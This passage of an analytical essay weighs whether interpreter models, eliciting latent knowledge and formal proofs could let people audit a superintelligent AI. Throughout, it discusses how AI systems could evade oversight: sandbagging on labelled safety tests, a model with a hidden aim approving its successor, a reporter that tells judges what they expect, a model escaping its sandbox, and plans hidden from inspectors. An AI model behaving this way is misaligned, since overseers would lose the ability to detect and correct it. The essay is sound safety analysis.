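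Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* describes how to build a broader interpreter. Transluce wants to write roughly 100,000 small programs that each run an experiment on the subject model, and to run each program on about 10,000 inputs. The interpreter would then learn to predict the results.

One such program looks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. It gives the subject a set of tasks twice, once with a label calling them a safety evaluation. Another AI grades the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports a problem if the labelled answers score more than 1.5 points lower than the unlabelled ones. Someone could ask the interpreter which kinds of task lead the program to report a problem, then run the program to check the interpreter's answer.

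The approach is attractive because it gives people an answer they can test themselves. But Transluce has not yet shown that the full scheme works, and each new subject would need its own experiments. This program would also miss a model that recognises evaluations without the label, because it would do equally badly both times.

### Is checking really easier than producing?

Leike rests much of his case on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, a weaker model may be able to supervise a stronger one, since supervising is the easier task. He points out that choosing a good smartphone takes far less effort than making one, and that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it. Some mathematical problems are extremely hard to solve even though anyone can check a solution quickly.

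These examples support the claim when the interpreter finds a fault, but not when it reports that there are none. The same difference appears in SAT, one of Leike's own examples, which is the problem of deciding whether some combination of on and off switches satisfies a long list of conditions. A computer can quickly check a proposed combination against the list, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm, in general, that no combination works.

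An alignment audit can find a problem or find nothing, and the second result is harder to check. Suppose model 1 reports that model 2 leaves a security hole in any code it writes for a certain bank. The developers can ask model 2 for such code a hundred times and look for the hole. If model 1 reports that it found nothing wrong, they can check only by searching again, and this is the report that lets model 2 take over as interpreter. Similarly, someone buying a smartphone can easily judge the camera, but it is much harder for her to make sure the phone isn't sending her messages to a stranger.

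Steinhardt thinks most oversight tasks are hard to do and easy to verify, but his clearest examples are also discoveries, such as finding a case where a coding assistant inserts malware. Even discoveries can be hard to verify. A commenter on his post mentions cheating that could fool expert programmers. Steinhardt answers that complicated behaviour should break down into simpler parts that people can check one by one. That may be true, but a clever enough cheat might look innocent in every part.

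The same commenter worries that a subject could learn to deceive its interpreter even when the interpreter is superhuman at grading answers. Developers can make this less likely by using the interpreter only for audits, so that the subject gets little practice at deceiving it. But the chain also requires developers to correct the subject, and the interpreter is much less useful for that if they use it only for audits.

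Leike has a clever way to test whether an interpreter reports the flaws it can detect. Researchers take good code and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train a copy of the model to tell the two versions apart, which shows roughly which flaws the model can detect. Then they ask the original model to critique the flawed version and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the trained copy detects 90% of the flaws and the critiques mention only 60%, the critiques leave out a third of what the model could have reported. Leike calls this difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would be a serious warning, while a small one is reassuring only about the kinds of flaw the researchers thought to plant.

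Filan raised the subtler problem that if an assistant's early critiques only sound good, each generation may get better at sounding good. This could happen because people reward an assistant for critiques that seem right to them, then use it to help train the next one. Leike agreed that the danger was real and proposed measuring it by training a model to be deceptive and seeing whether the assistants catch it. His team had also asked people who couldn't code to look for bugs with an AI's help, but these people didn't know what to ask it. So people may need to know a good deal about a subject before an AI can help them judge work on it, and they might not know enough when a superintelligence does the work.

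### The arithmetic of ten handovers

Even a very reliable inspection becomes risky when repeated many times. If each of ten handovers succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If each succeeds with probability 0.99, the result is about 0.90. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the risk builds up.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | All 5 succeed | All 10 succeed | All 20 succeed |
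|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Smaller gaps between generations help less than they seem to, because covering the same distance takes more handovers. Suppose developers replace ten handovers, each with a 0.95 probability of success, with twenty easier ones. Each of the twenty must succeed with a probability of about 0.975 to keep the same overall chance of success, which means halving the gap must also halve the risk of failure at each handover.

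Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the handovers are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the others. They probably aren't, since every inspector would use related tools and have similar training. In the most extreme case, the tools either work at every handover or fail at every handover, so all ten succeed with probability 0.95. That is much better than 0.60, but no later inspector would catch an earlier one's mistake.

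A missed fault can also make the next inspection worse. Suppose model 4 has a hidden aim, passes its inspection anyway, and is then put in charge of inspecting model 5. Leike warned that an AI in this position could give people results and techniques that, once adopted, would bring more power to itself or to a related system. Model 4 could approve a model 5 that has the same aim, and the people reading its report would feel safer than before. Even without a hidden aim, model 4 would pass any successor whose faults all fell within its own blind spots.

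The result therefore depends heavily on whether the chain can recover from a faulty interpreter. Suppose a sound interpreter produces a sound successor with probability 0.95, and a faulty one does so with probability r. If r is zero, the model at the end of ten handovers is sound with probability 0.60, as before. That probability rises to 0.73 if r is 0.1, and to 0.91 if r is 0.5. Raising r from zero to 0.5 therefore helps about as much as leaving r at zero and improving every handover from 0.95 to 0.99.

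Developers could raise r by keeping the old interpreters and having all of them examine each new model, though new models would soon be too advanced for the oldest interpreters to understand. Leike suggests training two AI researchers in different ways. One would learn from feedback that people give with AI help. The other would learn from easy tasks that people can judge, in the hope that it does equally well on hard ones. The two could check each other's answers. This works only if their faults differ and people discover the disagreement before a faulty model does something irreversible.

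Faults are especially likely to go undetected where the new model can do something the old one couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which a persistent model got out of its sandbox after the company's existing tests had missed the problem. OpenAI recovered, but people could read what the model had done and see that it was wrong. With a stronger model, they might have had to rely entirely on the interpreter's account.

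### Would companies spend their AIs on this?

A company with human-level AI researchers could use them to inspect its models or to build a more capable one. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capability. A company only a few months ahead of its nearest rival will have the same competitive reason to assign its AI researchers to capability work.

Leike replies that far fewer people work on alignment than on capability, so alignment has more to gain if AI automates both. That isn't obviously right. If a company has 50 people on alignment and 950 on capability, and AI multiplies the output of both groups by 100, capability still gets 19 times as much work.

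The reply is stronger if capability research is limited by more than labour. Large training runs need scarce chips and take months, so a hundred times as much thinking may not speed up progress a hundredfold. Alignment could then keep up even with a small share of the labour. Leike also notes that the company can use its current AI for alignment while the next one is training. But automated interpretability also needs a lot of computing power, which is why Leike wanted 20% of OpenAI's.

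Despite that promise, Leike said when he resigned in 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. An enforced halt like the one Plan A describes would remove much of the commercial pressure and give each inspector time to finish before the next model arrived.

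## The case that human-level understanding is not enough

Some critics think the audit would fail even if the halt happened, nobody was in a hurry, and the interpreters had all the computing power they needed, because people would still be unable to understand what they were looking at.

### Speed and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that he distinguishes several ways of being smarter than people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it thinks no faster. Bostrom compares this to the difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it had a textbook and a thousand years to study it.

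Slowing a system down gives an auditor more time to study its thinking, but doesn't make that thinking any less clever. An auditor who spends a year on one second of it has about 31.5 million times as long as the system had, and may still be unable to understand some of the ideas.

A person can carry out a system's calculations without understanding them. Someone who spends two hours working out microgpt's next letter by hand ends up with the letter but no idea why the network produced it. So although a person with pencil, paper and enough time could do every calculation a superintelligent system does, this doesn't show that the system's advantage in quality is only an advantage in speed, as one reply claims.

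A better reply is that people can learn to understand things that were once beyond everyone. Students now follow physics lectures that nobody in 1600 could have followed, and their brains are much the same. Bostrom makes a related point about "indirect reach", which is that different kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others and use them to do those tasks. He also counts a large, well-organised group of lesser minds as a possible superintelligence, at least for work that they can split up. Auditors of a halted system would have the advantage of working as a group, as well as more time.

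Adding auditors may not add much insight, though. A commenter on the reading guide used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so thousands of times as many people were making roughly as many major discoveries. Others replied that early scientists had found the easy things first, and a graphene researcher described how each experiment had been much harder than the last. These are rough counts from a forum debate, but either explanation could apply to an audit. A thousand auditors may waste most of their effort if large fields generally do, or they may make the easy discoveries first and not reach a hidden aim.

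### Concepts without a human counterpart

The system may also think in concepts that people don't have, as Christiano's network does when it simulates every atom in a room. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) add the example of an AI that predicts how a society will change using principles that don't refer to what any person wants or believes. They worry most about a messier case, in which the internals contain nothing that people would recognise as a concept. An interpreter could still label each pattern with the nearest human word, but the labels would mislead anyone who trusted them.

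Even so, the facts an auditor most needs may be ordinary ones, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might learn to translate a system's concepts much faster than they could have discovered them. They imagine aliens handing over the code that runs our universe as a simulation. People might need tens of thousands of years to work out its rules from scratch, but with the code running in front of them, they might match it to everyday things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this until someone can describe how people would recognise the right match.

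### When the whole is too big for one head

People can understand each part of a system without being able to understand the whole. In an old argument on an internet forum, one participant thought people could audit a large AI because they could look inside it. A sceptic replied with the example of a few million threads of code, all running at once and affecting one another. Whatever tools people used, the sceptic argued, a human would eventually have to understand the results, and a human brain can take in only so much.

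The optimist answered that people would use theorem provers, code checkers and sandboxes, none of which could improve themselves, instead of reading the code by hand. The AI would have to hand over records of its computation, and cryptography would keep it from knowing in advance which parts the auditors would check, so it couldn't safely fake any of them. This would work like a lie detector for questions about the AI's aims. The sceptic asked how well someone with an IQ of 60 and a lie detector would do against someone with an IQ of 150 who had something to hide.

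The sceptic seems too pessimistic about lie detectors. "Are you planning to hurt me?" is an easy question to think of, and a reliable answer would be very valuable. The clever person might evade it with a plan that causes harm only as a side effect, but a few more questions could cover that too. Building the lie detector would be much harder than thinking of the questions. The optimist assumed an AI that people had designed from readable parts, which trained networks don't have.

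People can build things that no one person understands, such as airliners, partly because they design the components to affect one another only in known ways. Remmelt, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in 2022 that neural networks don't divide up like this, because one neuron or circuit can do many jobs, depending on its surroundings. Similarly, a school pupil learns that the liver filters toxins from the blood, but a specialist realises that nobody could list everything it does. Remmelt concludes that inspecting a network's internals won't be enough to make it safe, partly because the harm depends on how its outputs affect the outside world.

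An audit could still look for particular dangers without a complete account of the network. Doctors don't know everything a liver does, but they can detect a failing one with a blood test. However, they learned what to look for from many failing livers, and nobody has ever seen a superintelligence with a hidden aim.

### What Yampolskiy's argument rules out

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that explanations of advanced AI have two limits that no amount of study can remove. Unexplainability means that for some of the AI's decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

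His example is a bank whose neural network looks at 100 facts about each loan applicant. A list of all the facts and weights would explain nothing to the applicant. The bank could instead name the two most important facts, but that would leave out the other 98, which also affected the decision.

Suppose, for example, that each fact about an applicant adds to or subtracts from a score, and the bank lends if the total is above zero. The two most important facts together subtract 5. If each of the other 98 adds 0.04, the total is −1.08 and the bank refuses, as the two main facts would suggest. If each adds 0.06, the total is +0.88 and the bank lends, although both of the main facts counted against the applicant.

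The general argument comes from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N ones and zeros, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings. With N = 3, there are eight strings and seven shorter ones, including the empty string. So no method can give every string its own shorter version. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as one long string, and some of these strings will have no shorter description that keeps all the information.

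In his argument about incomprehensibility, he treats a proof that the decision was right as the ideal explanation. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by proving that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three legal replies at each of 11 turns, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play to check. A person checking one a minute would need about a year and a half of full-time work. With six replies at each turn, the work would take about 3,000 years.

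Yampolskiy rejects the idea that more time would solve the problem. He says in *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), a Future of Life Institute interview with Lucas Perry, that the obstacle is overall complexity. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a system might weigh a million variables at once. He accepts that writing things down and using narrow AIs would help, but doubts they would be enough.

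His argument shows that an explanation can't always be both exact and short enough to understand, but it doesn't establish that this is true of the decisions an auditor cares about. Trained networks aren't random strings, and at least one small network, Astra's handmade Breakout player, has a readable summary that is exact or nearly so. That was an easy case, and we can't tell from the compression argument alone how many harder ones can be explained this way.

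Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding what arbitrary programs do, and to Gödel's proof that some true mathematical statements are unprovable. He reasons that if explanations are like proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. He may be right about explanations that show whether a decision was correct, but the network's calculation is always one exact explanation of why it made the decision. The only difficulty is that the calculation is far too long to follow.

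An auditor can often ask a narrower question that doesn't require understanding everything the bank's network does. To find out whether it uses an applicant's race, she can change that fact, leave the other 99 alone, and see whether the decision changes. She would also have to check whether the network uses other facts, such as the applicant's address, as proxies for race.

Perry makes a similar point about children. Parents give them simplified explanations all the time, and this does no harm if the parents care about them. Yampolskiy agrees, but answers that such a child is not in control. He adds that a simplified explanation leaves out more of the decision as the gap in intelligence grows. This is a good answer, because a child can rely on a parent's goodwill, while auditors are trying to find out whether the AI has any.

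Auditors can at least measure how much a simplified explanation leaves out. If the two main facts predict the bank's decision 95% of the time, the explanation is useful for most purposes. But it would be much less reassuring if the network had a hidden aim that affected only the other 5% of decisions.

People disagree about how much such partial knowledge is worth. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece by Tamlyn Hunt in Scientific American, argues that a superintelligence would exploit any flaw, however small, so only a flawless solution would work. Leike told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution only has to be good enough. Yampolskiy's view is close to Leike's. He thinks safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which he considers better than nothing.

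### An interpreter that is both able and safe

If people can't make the summaries themselves, they need an AI to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chicken-and-egg problem with this in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to their book. If brilliant human scientists can't tell what an AI is thinking, a weak AI probably can't either. An AI clever enough to do it is likely to be dangerous itself, and may not do exactly what people ask.

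An interpreter can be both useful and safe only if the ability it needs to read a given AI is below the level at which the interpreter becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think the ability needed to read a superintelligence is probably above that level, and they expect the required ability to keep rising because smarter AIs will have thoughts that are harder to understand.

Small steps are one way around this, but they don't keep the interpreters below d. Late in the chain, every interpreter would be dangerous if it had bad aims, and people would rely on the previous interpreter's report that it didn't. The chain therefore solves the chicken-and-egg problem only if each inspection shows that the next interpreter can be trusted. When Perry described a chain of this kind, Yampolskiy called it a great proposal but worried that more steps and more agents would leave more room for error. He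 also doubted that people have a consistent set of values for the AIs to stay aligned with. That is a problem for anyone deciding what a superintelligence should want, but a much smaller one for an auditor looking for an escape plan.

A narrow interpreter could avoid the problem more directly. A chess program can be far better than any human at chess and pose no threat, yet Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI that is better at interpreting other AIs as if it must also be more dangerous. Transluce's small model already describes neurons better than a much larger general model does. So brilliant scientists failing at a task doesn't show that a limited AI will fail too.

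A narrow interpreter may not be able to do a whole audit. It would need to know a good deal of chemistry to see that a plan for a factory is really a plan for a chemical weapon, and it would need to know about people and politics to see that a friendly letter is an attempt to manipulate a minister. An interpreter with this knowledge might still be fairly safe if it could only answer questions and had no aims of its own, but people would have to check that it had no aims of its own.

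### The diamond in the vault

Even if people find an interpreter that is clever enough and harmless, they still have to train it to report what the subject knows, and they can reward only the answers they can judge. Christiano and colleagues call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating a complicated set of locks, traps and other machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the vault camera's video so far and a possible action sequence, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs the predictor on many action sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. The action sequences are often too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted video.

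A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because someone has replaced it with a fake. In the second case, the predictor must have represented the swap somehow to work out what the camera would show. People therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" An interpreter model would do the same job in an audit.

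People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two things it might learn to do. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports its content. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
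|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber walks out with the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| The robber tapes a photograph over the lens, clumsily | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

People can train the reporter only on cases like the first three, where both versions give the same answers and so get the same score. But people built the reporter for cases like the last, where the human simulator tells them only what they already believe.

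Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose the human trainers label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because a certain reflection always fools them. A reporter that simulates them perfectly scores 100%, while an honest one scores 99%, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of possible fixes and find a way each could fail. In one, the person who plans the tampering also labels the case, because she knows what she did even if an observer missed it. If the camera's software has 100 flaws, for example, she might use one that the observer doesn't think to check. But the reporter could learn to simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. It would then pass every test and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

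AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. But Christiano and colleagues point out that, even if the assistants are honest, the reporter could learn to simulate a person who has an assistant's help, and it would fail whenever the subject knew something that the assistant couldn't explain. This may happen often, because training knowledge into a network can take less compute than reaching it through reasoning that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. A chain of interpreters might therefore leave out something important even if the reports at every step are honest.

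Other fixes depend on how the reporter reaches its answers. A human simulator has to imitate a person's whole way of thinking to answer even one question, so developers could penalise reporters for being complicated or slow, or train a separate reporter for each question. Both methods favour an honest reporter if translation is simple, but it may not be simple when the predictor models atoms and the question is about a diamond. Developers could also compare answers across nearly identical cases. If the reporter mentions tampering only when a person would have noticed it, it is probably a simulator. Christiano and colleagues think a clever enough reporter might learn to look consistent, though they are much less sure of this objection.

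Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They call an answer y to a question about some fact Y honest if

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the AI observes)

for every other possible answer z, where P stands for the AI's own beliefs. An honest answer is therefore the AI's best guess, and it can be wrong.

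In one example, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct, and the difference appears only when a flaw is too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues proved that when the judge (here, the engineer) makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, no training method based only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty. If the judge makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, an AI that always earns the best possible score will be dishonest.

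The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is. It covers training methods that don't favour one AI over another when both perform equally well. Real training may favour simpler solutions, and an honest reporter might be the simpler one. The theorem also doesn't rule out using a network's internals as feedback, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Christiano and colleagues likewise thought that developers would need to look beyond the reporter's answers. This is a reason to audit an AI by reading its internals, provided people can do so without relying on a reporter that has the same problem.

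Access to the numbers is not enough for this. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone measures distances with lasers and sends all the readings to a person. She has the same data as the drone's AI but still can't make out the object in front of the drone.

According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment seem to have one of two hopes. The first is that reporters will be honest without much trouble, because translating what the predictor knows is the natural way to answer questions. The second is that weaker AIs, whose work people can still check, will solve the problem before anyone has to question a superintelligence. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%. More than four years later, Friedl and colleagues clarified the problem but offered no solution.

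### A subject that expects an inspection

The subject in the vault example does nothing to mislead the reporter, but a superintelligence that expected an audit might try to control what the inspectors saw. It could keep its plans in a form that their tools would miss, or plant evidence of a harmless aim. Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could tailor a believable lie to a particular person's limits, which would make its account of itself very unreliable.

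Halting the system gives the inspectors some protection. A stopped network can't react to what they find, so it would have to prepare any deception in advance. The inspectors could develop new tools after it had stopped and choose at random what to check. If a plan left traces in 5% of the system's records, a random check of 100 records would include at least one trace more than 99% of the time. But the inspectors would still have to recognise it as a trace, and they might not be able to if the system was much cleverer than they were.

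A system can also become harder to read without any plan to deceive, because developers trained it until their detectors stopped going off. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that developers would do this because they would have no other way to fix a system that set off the detectors.

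## The case for proof in place of understanding

A superintelligence might fool a detector or the person reading the detector's results, but it couldn't prove a false statement. Hassabis hoped that mathematicians would prove things about a paused system. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that people don't need to understand a powerful AI as long as they run only software that comes with a proof of its safety.

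People would first write a specification, an exact statement in a formal language of what a program must and must not do. An AI would then write the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Both might run to millions of lines, and people would read neither. They would instead run a proof checker, a small program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. The checker for Metamath, one of the languages for such proofs, is only 300 lines of Python, so people can read all of it.

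The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. In the chain of interpreters, a report that a model has no faults is very hard to check. Proofs would solve this problem, because a proof that a program has no fault of a certain kind is easy to check, whether or not the AI that wrote it is honest.

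Tegmark and Omohundro also want chips that run only programs that have a valid proof, so that nobody could skip the procedure. They would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

### A specification for finding the largest number

Suppose people want a program that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. They call the numbers a, b, c and d, call the result m, and write this specification:

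m ≥ a, m ≥ b, m ≥ c and m ≥ d

A program that ignores its inputs and always returns 63 meets this specification perfectly. So people have to add a second condition:

m = a or m = b or m = c or m = d

Only the right answer satisfies both.

The AI writes a program that sets m to a, then compares m with b, c and d in turn, and sets m to the new number whenever that number is larger. The proof shows that after every step, m is one of the numbers so far and is at least as large as all of them. This is true at the start, when a is the only number so far. If it is true before a step and the next number is larger than m, then m becomes that number, which is also larger than everything before it. If the next number isn't larger, m stays the same and the statement is still true. It is therefore true after the last step, which is what the specification requires.

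Testing the program on every possible input would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. The proof covers every input in a few lines, and the same argument works for a list of a million numbers, which has too many possible values for anyone to test them all.

But if people had forgotten the second condition, the checker would also have approved the program that always returns 63. It can't detect that they asked for the wrong thing. They also have to make sure that the AI hasn't added any assumptions of its own, because it could prove anything if it were free to choose its assumptions.

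### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem against explaining AI, and the theorem can seem to rule out proof as well. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A behavioural property depends only on what a program does, however its code is written.

To see why, suppose someone had a tool that could always correctly report whether any given program would ever email a password to a stranger. For any program P that sends no email, they could write a new program that runs P and then emails the password to a stranger. The new program sends the password only if P finishes, so they could use the tool to find out whether P finishes.

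Alan Turing had already proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself, then runs forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The answer would be wrong either way. So the email tool can't exist, and similar arguments rule out tools for other behaviours.

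The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, as the example with four numbers shows. Auditors don't need a verdict on every possible program. They can demand a proof with each program and reject any program without one. They will reject some safe programs this way but never accept one that violates the specification. They can also require a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit, so that every program finishes.

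Rice's theorem is therefore a better argument against inspecting arbitrary systems than against building a system so that its safety can be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro make the opposite mistake and expect too much of proof. They argue that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof must have a violation that a clever AI could find. This is true in principle, since checking every state would count as a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system could be safe even though nobody will ever prove it.

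### What proofs of ordinary code cost

The best-known verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers completed the first proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, though the developers thought they could do it again in under 10. Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144.

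At 25 person-years for 8,700 lines, a system of ten million lines would take about 29,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study suggesting that proofs grow with the square of the size of the statement to prove, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long. Changes to the code also require work on the proofs, which took about a person-year for one feature added to seL4.

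By 2026, AI had greatly reduced the effort this work required, as it had in mathematics. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how a team used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify the whole of xv6, another small kernel, in 102 days, including the time spent inventing the method. The kernel's programmers had not written it with verification in mind, and the proof covers the actual bytes the computer runs. The team found 11 bugs in the kernel. They didn't have to read the proofs, but they had to plan the work in detail, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as the paper.

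Other projects from the same year are similar. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a system that wrote the proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours for $467, once people had supplied the main specifications and a library of trusted facts. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents translated CompCert, a verified compiler, into the proof language Lean in six weeks, though translating an existing proof is presumably easier than finding a new one. These jobs are much larger than the benchmark tasks Tegmark describes in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. In those tasks, AI given only a specification produced a program with a valid proof 82% of the time in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean.

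The largest project was Google DeepMind's verification of the code behind the messaging app Signal, announced in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that it took four weeks. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each altered version was insecure. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the machine works. At a line a minute, one person working full time would need about 54 years to read the proofs and about 11 weeks to read the lines that have to be trusted.

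So deciding what to prove now takes the most effort. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the DeepMind researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that wrote proofs for 16,700 lines of code without help, but experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards.

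The parts that a proof takes as given can also be wrong. Besides the bugs in the kernel, the xv6 team found one in the formal description of the processor, which such a proof has to assume is correct. The Signal proof takes the lowest-level cryptography as given. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof probably wouldn't expose a malicious version of the app with extra code for copying people's messages.

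### Why learned weights are harder

A proof about a kernel can go through the code one function at a time, because programmers gave each function a job, but a trained network isn't divided up this way. Its task often has no specification either, since nobody can write an exact definition of a picture of a 4. Much of the earlier work on verifying networks proved narrower properties, for example that small changes to a single picture won't change the network's answer.

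Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models are too messy to verify formally, and they don't expect people to deploy the models. They would use neural networks to discover new knowledge and methods, have an AI turn these into ordinary code with a proof, and then run only the code. Tegmark compares this to a scientist who works out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. He says people would ask for the method as code and verify that, rather than put the scientist at the controls.

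Getting the method out of the network may well require interpretability, but people wouldn't have to trust the interpreter, because any code it produced that violated the specification would fail the check. This is a big advantage over a chain of interpreters that people have to trust. The proof can't ensure that the code is as capable as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss, because they think networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. The networks Astra designed for handwritten digits did far worse than trained ones, which is some evidence against this. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent AIs can turn a larger share of what they know into code. That could be true, but then the method might start working only once the dangerous system exists.

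If people want to deploy the network itself, they have to prove things about its weights. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because a network of fixed size that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one. A usable proof has to cover enormous numbers of inputs at once, and writing one requires knowing something about how the network works.

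Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the same task as the toy specification. They trained 151 tiny networks, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, using a learned method quite unlike the program above. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most.

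The team wrote 102 kinds of proof that a network's accuracy is at least some value. The simplest kind tries every input. A shorter kind uses the fact that information takes only three paths through the network. The team used this to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The shortest proofs use everything the team had worked out about the network's method.

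| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Uses the three paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Uses the full explanation (one of the best versions) | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives roughly how many more numbers someone would need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's account of its structure. Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained, and the team could also learn about a network by seeing which short proofs worked. People, or an AI working for them, need to understand a trained network to find a proof short enough to use, so proof doesn't seem to be a way to avoid understanding these networks.

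The shorter proofs also guaranteed less. A 95.3% guarantee leaves out about 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs, and a hidden aim could affect any of them. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length, but every explanation left out some small effects that looked like noise.

In practice these effects mostly cancel, but a proof has to assume the worst unless its author can show why they do. If each of ten layers could inflate a result by up to 10%, for example, the proof would have to allow for a total error of 159%, even if the real error was close to zero. The team had a similar problem even with the one-layer networks. When they simplified four sets of weights separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee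 worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability wouldn't help. They suggest researchers might have to settle for guarantees that hold in typical cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites the follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025, recommends compact proofs for grading explanations of a network, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. This is useful for interpretability but falls far short of proving that a large model is safe. A model with a trillion weights is about 120 million times the size of those Gross and colleagues studied. Cryptographic theory also describes behaviours that someone could hide in a network where no efficient inspection would find them.

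### Writing down "does not harm people"

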